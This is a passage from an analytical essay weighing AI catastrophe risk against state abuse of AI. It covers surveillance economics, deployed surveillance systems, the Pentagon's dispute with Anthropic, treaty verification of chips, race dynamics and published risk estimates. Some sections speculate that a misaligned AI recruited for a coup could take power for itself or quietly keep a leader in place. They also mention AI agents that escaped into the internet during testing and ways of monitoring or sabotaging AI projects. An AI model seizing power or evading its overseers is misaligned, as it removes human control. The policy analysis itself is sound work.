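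The historical part of this argument is sound as far as it goes, but rulers' need for citizens is not the only thing that protects citizens' rights. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens who can still vote could also use their votes to secure a share of AI profits while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a right becomes easier to remove once its holders have no leverage, and that money and propaganda might weaken voters before they acted. Much therefore depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while people still did a third of the work, they could still strike.

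The gradual version is also harder to stop with the precautions that Davidson and colleagues propose. Even if an audit found no hidden loyalties in any model, the process would continue, because each system would be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this gradual process.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Surveillance is the work in which machines can already replace the most people. Suppose 300 million people each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, and 50 of them make about 37 English words). That is 300 million × 100 × 50 = 1.5 trillion tokens a day. At 5 cents per million tokens, a government could have an AI model read all of it for $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year, which is about 9 cents per person.

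In August 2025, OpenAI charged 5 cents per million input tokens for GPT-5 nano, a small model. If the price has fallen tenfold since then, the bill would be $7,500 a day. A government that wanted better judgement could pay $5 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's strongest public model in late 2025. The bill would then be $7.5 million a day, or about $2.7 billion a year. American intelligence agencies receive over $100 billion a year. The instructions to the model and its replies would add to the bill, but probably not enough to make such a system unaffordable for a rich state.

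Human readers would cost far more. One person's 100 messages contain about 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Someone reading for eight hours could cover 32 people, so the government would need more than nine million readers every day to cover 300 million people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers for a population of about 16 million, yet most East Germans' conversations went unrecorded. At the same proportions, a country of 300 million would need about 1.7 million staff and over three million informers, any of whom might leak secrets, take bribes or lose faith in the government.

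The calculation covers only reading the messages. The government would first have to obtain them, which is difficult if people encrypt them, and it would still need police to act on the results. A model that wrongly flagged one message in a million would still raise 30,000 false alarms a day. A democracy would need people to check them, though a dictatorship might not bother.

### Surveillance systems in use

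Governments and police forces already use cheaper surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found many of the same features that help repression in both democracies and autocracies, including databases that officials had linked or put to new uses, and safeguards that users ignored. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

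In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines medical, biometric, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that fairly simple rules determine whom the police detain. Moscow's Sfera system was introduced as a way to pay metro fares with one's face, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some people who had protested before reported that police arrested them just before public holidays, before any protest had taken place.

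Some of the same weaknesses appear in democracies. The company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in over 6,000 American cities. Police must record why they search its data, but many give such vague reasons that audits reveal little. Officers who operate Britain's facial recognition vans have wide discretion over when to use them. In Amsterdam, developers found that SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens. A series of audits, a kind of check that Xinjiang lacks, led the city to drop it. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled.

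Most of these systems replace people who do surveillance but leave arrests to human police. The clearest threat to human judgement about force comes from Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The army said analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If those reports are right, analysts could have refused to approve a target, but the pace of the work gave them almost no chance to.

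The study cannot show how often such systems lead to abuse, because Sania and colleagues chose cases with enough public documents to examine and looked for features that help repression before looking for ones that restrain it. But their evidence shows that a government can do serious harm with AI far weaker than the systems Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

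Companies that supply AI to governments can also refuse some uses of it, as Anthropic did in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

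The Pentagon replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. This position is reasonable in principle, because elected governments answer to voters for how they use force and the directors of a private company do not. But a promise to stay within the law offers less protection when the government interprets the law in secret, as it did in deciding that nearly all Americans' phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Military policies offer even less protection, because the department that writes them can change them.

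After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. He could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Instead he used two rarely invoked security laws, and the company had to challenge his use of each in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products.

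The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unconstitutional. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling blocked Trump's ban and an order by Hegseth barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

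On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by the company, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

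On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

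Katsas's concern is serious for a commander, since a weapon that stops working in battle can get people killed. It also shows how the limit on rulers could change as armies automate. Military law in most democracies protects a soldier who refuses an unlawful order, at least in principle, but the same governments may regard a model that declines a task because of its maker's rules as a faulty product. Carvalho has the opposite worry, that AI companies could become important enough to coerce a country by cutting off its access. Anthropic was not in that position, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. That also makes one company's refusal a weak protection against surveillance, and it is weaker still if a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

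### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would also have to worry about whether the AI obeyed him. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal philosopher Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI escapes every government's control, and that people who fear AI in the wrong hands have missed this larger danger. He thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable to it as democracies, just as they cannot keep out a market crash or polluted air.

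The comparison is a little too strong, because pollution drifts in from abroad, whereas a ruler's own AI runs on computers in his territory and stops when he cuts the power. But once he has dismissed the people who used to do the work, he could switch off a disobedient system only by shutting down his own police or tax office. Kaczynski made a similar argument on a larger scale, that turning the machines off would eventually amount to suicide.

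A coup using AI would be especially risky for its leader. As a participant in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion pointed out, the leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the plan. This would give a misaligned system a very good opportunity to take power for itself. The same participant thought that the AI handing over power would be good evidence that it was aligned with the leader. Another replied that a misaligned system might leave the leader in place for a while because he was useful to it. He would then believe he had won, and for some time nobody could tell whether he or the AI had taken power.

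Fear of this could make autocrats more cautious. A ruler might keep people in charge of the machines, or buy from several developers and use each system to check the others. The people he kept would have some of the leverage that soldiers and officials have now, but a few hundred engineers would be much easier to watch and reward than an army.

Caution also depends on accurate information, which autocrats are bad at getting. Even OpenAI took weeks or months to discover some of its agents' misbehaviour in 2026. In a dictatorship, an engineer who discovers that an AI has disobeyed the ruler must also decide whether it is safe to report it. Dictators have often been overthrown by their own generals, so a ruler may reasonably fear the people around him more than a fault in a machine that has worked well so far. If he relied on the machine for that reason and it escaped his control, his subjects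 would not get their power back.

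## Whether state control of intelligent machines trades one risk for the other

A government can forbid companies to build a machine, inspect their computers and punish them if they disobey. Nobody else can do all three, so people who fear uncontrollable machines usually turn to governments. People who fear secretive states then ask what else those governments would do with their new powers. Writers had set out much of this disagreement by the mid-2000s, before anyone had built a machine dangerous enough to ban.

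### The argument over openness, 2004 to 2008

The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Bill Joy in April 2000. Joy wanted an international regime to restrict dangerous technologies, modelled on the controls on nuclear weapons. Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, replied that restrictions push development out of public view, to "secretive government agencies", political movements and global corporations. His examples were the NSA, Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

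Cascio also doubted that any government would keep to a ban, because each would fear a rival's lead in AI more than it feared AI itself. He called such a lead a "singularity gap", after the missile gap of the early Cold War. The comparison is apt in a way he may not have intended, because the missile gap did not exist, yet fear of it helped drive an American arms build-up.

The history of biological weapons partly supports him. Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to give up such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its programme, as President Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. But that programme was older than the treaty and would probably have been secret anyway, and the United States did stop its own programme.

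Cascio's alternative was to publish how the new technologies work, so that millions of people could look for flaws and build defences, as they can with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct. He suggested, for example, that air monitors that detect germ attacks could send their data to millions of home computers instead of a few overloaded government ones. Terrorists and dictators would use the published knowledge too, but he expected the defenders to outnumber them.

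Kurzweil reached a similar view of bans the following year. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in AI, and that even this would probably fail. Dangerous work would continue underground, while responsible scientists would lose the tools they needed to defend against it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He also wanted the police to use computers to watch for misuse, overseen by judges and legislators.

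Kurzweil admitted that no protection against AI could be absolute, but he trusted an "open free-market system" more than "secretive government programs". He expected people to adopt AI gradually and eventually build it into their bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) expected the rich and powerful to get AI first, and everyone else to get it later if the powerful allowed it. He pointed out that Kurzweil's reasoning for leaving AI to the market would also leave nuclear weapons to the market, since people build and control those too. Kurzweil did not apply this reasoning consistently, and had argued with Joy in *The New York Times* that same month against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard thought AI more dangerous than viruses or bombs, and he wanted democratic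 governments to let the public make an informed choice and then regulate AI.

By 2008 Hibbard had stopped using nuclear weapons as a model. He still thought secrecy about them had arguably served humanity well, but only because such weapons do nothing except kill and destroy. The few people who control them have good reason not to use them, since they would wreck the economy they live on and lose their legitimacy. A small group that used AI selfishly would instead become richer and more powerful, and it could use AI to stop anyone else from building a rival system. Hibbard therefore wanted AI designs to be open as well as regulated.

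His argument against secrecy has held up well, and he anticipated the later worry that a few people with exclusive access to AI could seize a state. His case for open designs has held up less well. He assumed that many people reading a design would find its flaws, but people can interpret very few of the numbers in a trained model. Serious faults can go unnoticed for years even in readable code. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed passwords on a large share of the world's websites, was in a widely used open-source program for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Researchers learn a lot by experimenting on open-weight models, but anyone who downloads one can also train away its safeguards.

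Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics, yet the institute he had founded wanted strict limits on how people design AI. Hibbard also asked the institute how anyone would enforce those limits "if not by the force of government".

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *Superintelligence*, an essay about Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) interpreted Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps allowing only a small group of approved researchers to work on it.

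In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later considered a harder case, in which a technology is so cheap that governments would have to watch everyone. He imagined that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to suppress the discovery, but clever students would repeat it, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

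Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but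 thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

To leave that condition, states would need far stronger policing at home and some authority above them that could make them cooperate. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and refers suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

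He also mentions the cruder option of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might well accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 plotters worldwide, and the policy would imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

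Waiting for a civilization-destroying technology to appear before building a surveillance system might be fatal, because a recipe for the technology could spread in hours and the system would take years to build. Governments could instead build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is close to the danger Senator Church described in 1975. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system. Building it carefully in advance might also prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. Bostrom considers protection against such technologies a real reason for more surveillance, but does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

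The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the remedy would be dangerous even if human survival were all that mattered. A world state with orders to prevent dangerous inventions must first stay in power, so it has reason to crush dissent, hold back any industry that might produce rivals, and keep the most destructive weapons for itself. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, applied to a government. To run the Panopticon, the state would also need an AI that watches everybody and can send out armed police, one of the machines that people worried about misalignment would least want to build.

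Tabarrok sometimes writes as if Bostrom were proposing what he only examines. Tabarrok himself prefers faster progress, so that vaccines and other antidotes arrive in time, but an antidote doesn't help if the weapon reaches people first. His objection to a permanent world state is persuasive, and Caplan had earlier made the related point that a world government would have no freer rivals. The objection has much less force against a few hundred inspectors who visit data centres. Whether inspectors would be enough depends on how much equipment it takes to build a dangerous machine.

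### What a treaty would have to monitor

Yudkowsky eventually answered Hibbard's question plainly in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Developers could use up to 10²² operations without asking anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to notify a new international agency beforehand and show it all their training code. Larger runs would be illegal unless two thirds of the agency's council approved an exception.

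The agency would also require anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to keep them in a declared building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary households.

The draft can leave smaller groups of chips unmonitored because they would take years to break its outright ban. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but they would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

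Finding the chips would be harder than these figures suggest. The largest AI data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, are easy to see in satellite images. But seventeen H100s and their servers would fit in a back room and use roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as 15 to 20 American homes. Inspectors would need sales records, customs data and informers to find them.

Yudkowsky's old institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a fuller version that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps similar limits but changes who verifies compliance. The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each would use its own intelligence agencies to check that the other was complying. Intelligence agencies and police would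 find the chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring electricity use, encouraging whistleblowers and making surprise inspections.

This is probably more realistic than trusting a new international agency, since neither government is likely to take an outsider's word. But it gives the work to the kind of agency that courts and legislatures have found hardest to supervise. Those agencies would also have a strong new reason for secrecy, because revealing how they find hidden chips would help other states hide them.

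The agreement would restrict research as well as chips, which brings it closer to Bostrom's harder case. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the agreement's limit. At sixfold a year, a developer could match it within the limit after about nine months. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to divide the limit by six every year. In a little over two and a half years it would fall a hundredfold, to 10²² operations, which 16 chips can perform in a fortnight. After that, inspectors would have to inspect ever smaller machines.

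Scher and colleagues would avoid this by banning the research that produces such savings. They say the ban would be narrow, and they would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. But research is harder to monitor than chips, because someone can develop a new training method with only a notebook and a modest computer. Officials would therefore have to keep track of what a large number of mathematicians and programmers were working on. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected reactors and fuel for over sixty years without becoming a tyranny, which is a reassuring precedent for the agreement's controls on chips, but its inspectors have never had to do much monitoring of this kind.

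Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they expect less of that risk than on the present course. They may be right, because a halt would keep rulers from acquiring the AI workforce that could replace soldiers and officials. But the agreement deliberately preserves access to current AI, so rulers would keep systems that can already read a whole country's messages for a few cents per person.

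Countries that refused to join would be a further problem. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, members would not themselves have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other members. The agreement starts with sanctions and allows members to disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. A note to the earlier draft equates the danger of a non-member having a single superintelligence with that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that believed this could justify almost any intrusion, and citizens would struggle to judge the claim because the evidence would come from the government's spies.

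### Resilience in place of prevention

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this approach is based on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly, but over decades. They expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may access.

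They object to restricting who can have advanced AI, partly because they doubt it would work. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Restriction would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies or agencies, so one failure or abuse could affect the whole society. They prefer to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a swindler, so fraud is better stopped by the recipient's email system, which can check where the message came from.

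On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. This counts against Cascio and Hibbard's hope that openness would help defenders more than attackers. But the centre found nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and a country could adopt such practice without surveillance.

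Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. Bostrom's black balls are by definition harms that ordinary defences cannot absorb, and an escaped machine that nobody could recapture would be another. Narayanan and Kapoor think such machines unlikely, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That is a serious risk, but it has to be weighed against the risk of forgoing those measures if AI turns out not to be normal. AI has advanced very fast since they wrote, but that alone does not refute their forecast of slow change, which was mainly about how long organizations take to adopt new methods.

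Better security and faster recovery are worth having on either view, because they give governments little new power and would limit the damage from both misaligned agents and criminals. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will still want further measures.

### A secret project to build it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the government to build superintelligence itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that the United States would have a government project like the Manhattan Project by about 2028. He thought AI companies guarded their work so poorly that China could steal it, and he compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He argued that a project behind military security could keep a lead over China and use part of it to make the machine safe. He also expected the constitution, the courts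 and the military chain of command to restrain the project better than a company's board restrains its chief executive.

He has a point about companies, which voters cannot remove, but the safeguards he relies on are the ones that secrecy weakens most. The NSA's collection of telephone records stayed hidden for over eleven years, even though a court and two congressional committees were supposed to oversee it. That is far longer than the Manhattan Project, which took about three years. Congress paid roughly $2 billion for the bomb, and only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after becoming president.

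The Manhattan Project did not end American democracy, and in 1946 Congress put nuclear energy under a civilian commission. Hibbard's distinction matters here because the controllers of a superintelligence could perhaps use it to run a country, for example by replacing the civil service or watching the population, which nobody could do with an atomic bomb.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute Aschenbrenner's conclusion using his own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a state would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

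The first danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was complete. The United States could try to hide the project, but its chips, electricity use and researchers would be hard to conceal. If spies got in, they could copy the work, and the American lead would disappear.

The machine might also escape the state's control. If it could defeat every other army, it could presumably defeat its owner's too. A project could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for rivals to respond, and that speed would also leave its own engineers the least time to test it.

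People who kept control of such a machine would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman draw on Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Power* (2024). Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of limiting despotic power, and superintelligence might provide so much power that no limit would hold. In that case, Katzke and Futerman say, the best anyone could hope for might be an enlightened despot. They add that a project in a race has to be fast and secret, so the public would have no say in what the machine was built to obey.

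If this is right, a secret project would make both risks worse. This conclusion assumes that AI would give one side a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and several countries keep similar capabilities, the case for racing is weaker, but so are the dangers of losing control and of one group becoming dominant.

### Sabotage, trust and the choice to hold back

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let such a project finish. They picture a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. China would have reason to stop the project because it might either succeed or lose control of its machine. They expect each side to deter the other by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.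 A state would begin by spying, then corrupt training runs in ways that look like ordinary bugs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary pause because armies want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". It favors deterrence by sabotage, which needs no treaty but requires capable secret services with a standing mission inside foreign AI companies. According to the paper, a state could spy on most such companies using only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Thousands of engineers would become intelligence targets, and their own governments would have grounds to watch them as possible spies or saboteurs.

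The secrecy that makes sabotage attractive could also start a war by mistake. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and if a large one failed during a crisis, its owners might blame a rival that had done nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues see part of this problem and propose clear warnings about what each side would do, remote sites for data centres, and inspections by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules. With those additions, their plan would need much of the inspection that Scher and colleagues want. Both plans would also track chips.

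Katzke and Futerman think that states could agree to hold back, because each would prefer a world in which nobody races. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little trust in its rival to choose it.

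The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. Suppose a government expects to keep control of its machine and so values racing alone at 9 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 8p, and holding back is better only if the rival is more likely than not to hold back too. At 10 or above, racing is always better, however much the government trusts its rival. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is therefore about how good it would be to win, and an official who takes misalignment lightly will set that value too high.

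A government might also race to build superintelligence knowing the danger. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape and threaten human survival. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate them. Leaders who consider domination by China as bad as extinction will go ahead. Most other people, who would be exposed to the risk of an American superintelligence without having been asked, might weigh domination and extinction differently.

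Verification would change such calculations by making each side more confident in the other, but the two governments have made little visible progress on it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

### Licensing without a law

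The United States began to control the release of AI models in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

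In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because if testers published every question they ask about building weapons, developers could train models to pass, and the questions might help somebody build a weapon. But these risks don't explain why the public should not know what counts as a failure or who decides.

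The case of Anthropic shows the harm the secrecy does. Three months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, another department made it withdraw its best products. The second decision may have been unrelated to the first, and may have been a sensible response to a dangerous model. But without published standards, outsiders cannot tell a safety measure from a punishment, and other companies may decide it is safer not to annoy the government. Early access also gives officials up to a month with a model that nobody else outside the company that made it can use. Intelligence agencies could use that month to help repair the software flaws the model finds, or to exploit them.

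This is still the mildest level of danger from the state. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, the public knows about it, and courts and elections still work. But the framework offers neither the regulation Hibbard asked for, which the public would understand and have chosen, nor the knowledge Cascio asked for, which everyone could use.

The framework may not have done much about uncontrollable machines either. A check before release comes too late for models that misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's did in the spring when they reached the internet during testing. Open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded cannot be recalled, and foreign developers can release more without U.S. government approval.

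Three proposals in Congress would write some of this into law, but none had passed into law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

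The SAFE AI Act fits the 2026 incidents best, because evaluators inside a company might notice within days what OpenAI's staff missed for weeks. But it would also give the state its closest view of the most powerful technology in private hands, and most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. A statute would at least give companies something to cite in court and Congress a reason to demand reports. Congress could also give the law an expiry date, like the one that has repeatedly brought the surveillance agencies back for a vote. A lapse would be riskier for AI than for wiretapping. When Section 702 lapsed in June, existing court orders kept the surveillance going, but if an AI law lapsed during a deadlock, companies could release their most dangerous models before Congress renewed it.

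## Which risk is likelier and which is worse

A government that accepts more of one risk to reduce the other needs some idea of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Several people have published a probability for one of the two risks, but their estimates cover different outcomes and time periods and need adjusting before anyone can compare them.

### The published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. An existential catastrophe, as he defines it, destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if some people survive. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists his figure alongside others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated 5% in 2021 and later raised this to more than 10%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have strong records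 of predicting political and economic events, gave only a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He added that the danger did not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

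For the risk from states, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, written for 80,000 Hours by the same person who made that estimate, puts it at "much less than 1%". A far higher figure comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026). It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve the alignment problem.

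| Estimate by | Date | Outcome | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021, later revised | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | None | 5%, then over 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| 80,000 Hours | 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | About a century | None | Below 1% |
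| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| nonplus | November 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Long term | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | About 23% |

Ord's 10% is for a century and Hubinger's 10% is for a decade, so they disagree a great deal. If the risk were the same in every decade, Ord's figure would come to about 1% per decade, and Hubinger's would come to 65% over a century. The risk is unlikely to be spread that evenly, since most of it probably falls in the years when superintelligence first appears. Hubinger was also describing a narrower outcome than Ord's, in which everybody dies.

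Even one person's estimate can vary. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he said his own estimate was above 50%. He has explained that he gives lower figures to allow for colleagues who are less worried. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), written by staff at MIRI, quotes both estimates. It gives no percentage of its own, but it calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

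The superforecasters' low figure should carry somewhat less weight given their record. They had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two did so in July of that year. This is evidence that they underestimated how fast AI would advance, but weaker evidence that they misjudged what a very capable AI would do.

### Why heads of government dominate the 23%

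In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. Two routes account for the largest shares. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the army and police at home, so he doesn't need a coup and only has to extend that control abroad. In the other, the leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. The company has the machines and the people who understand them, while the leader has soldiers and legal authority and can protect the company from prosecutors.

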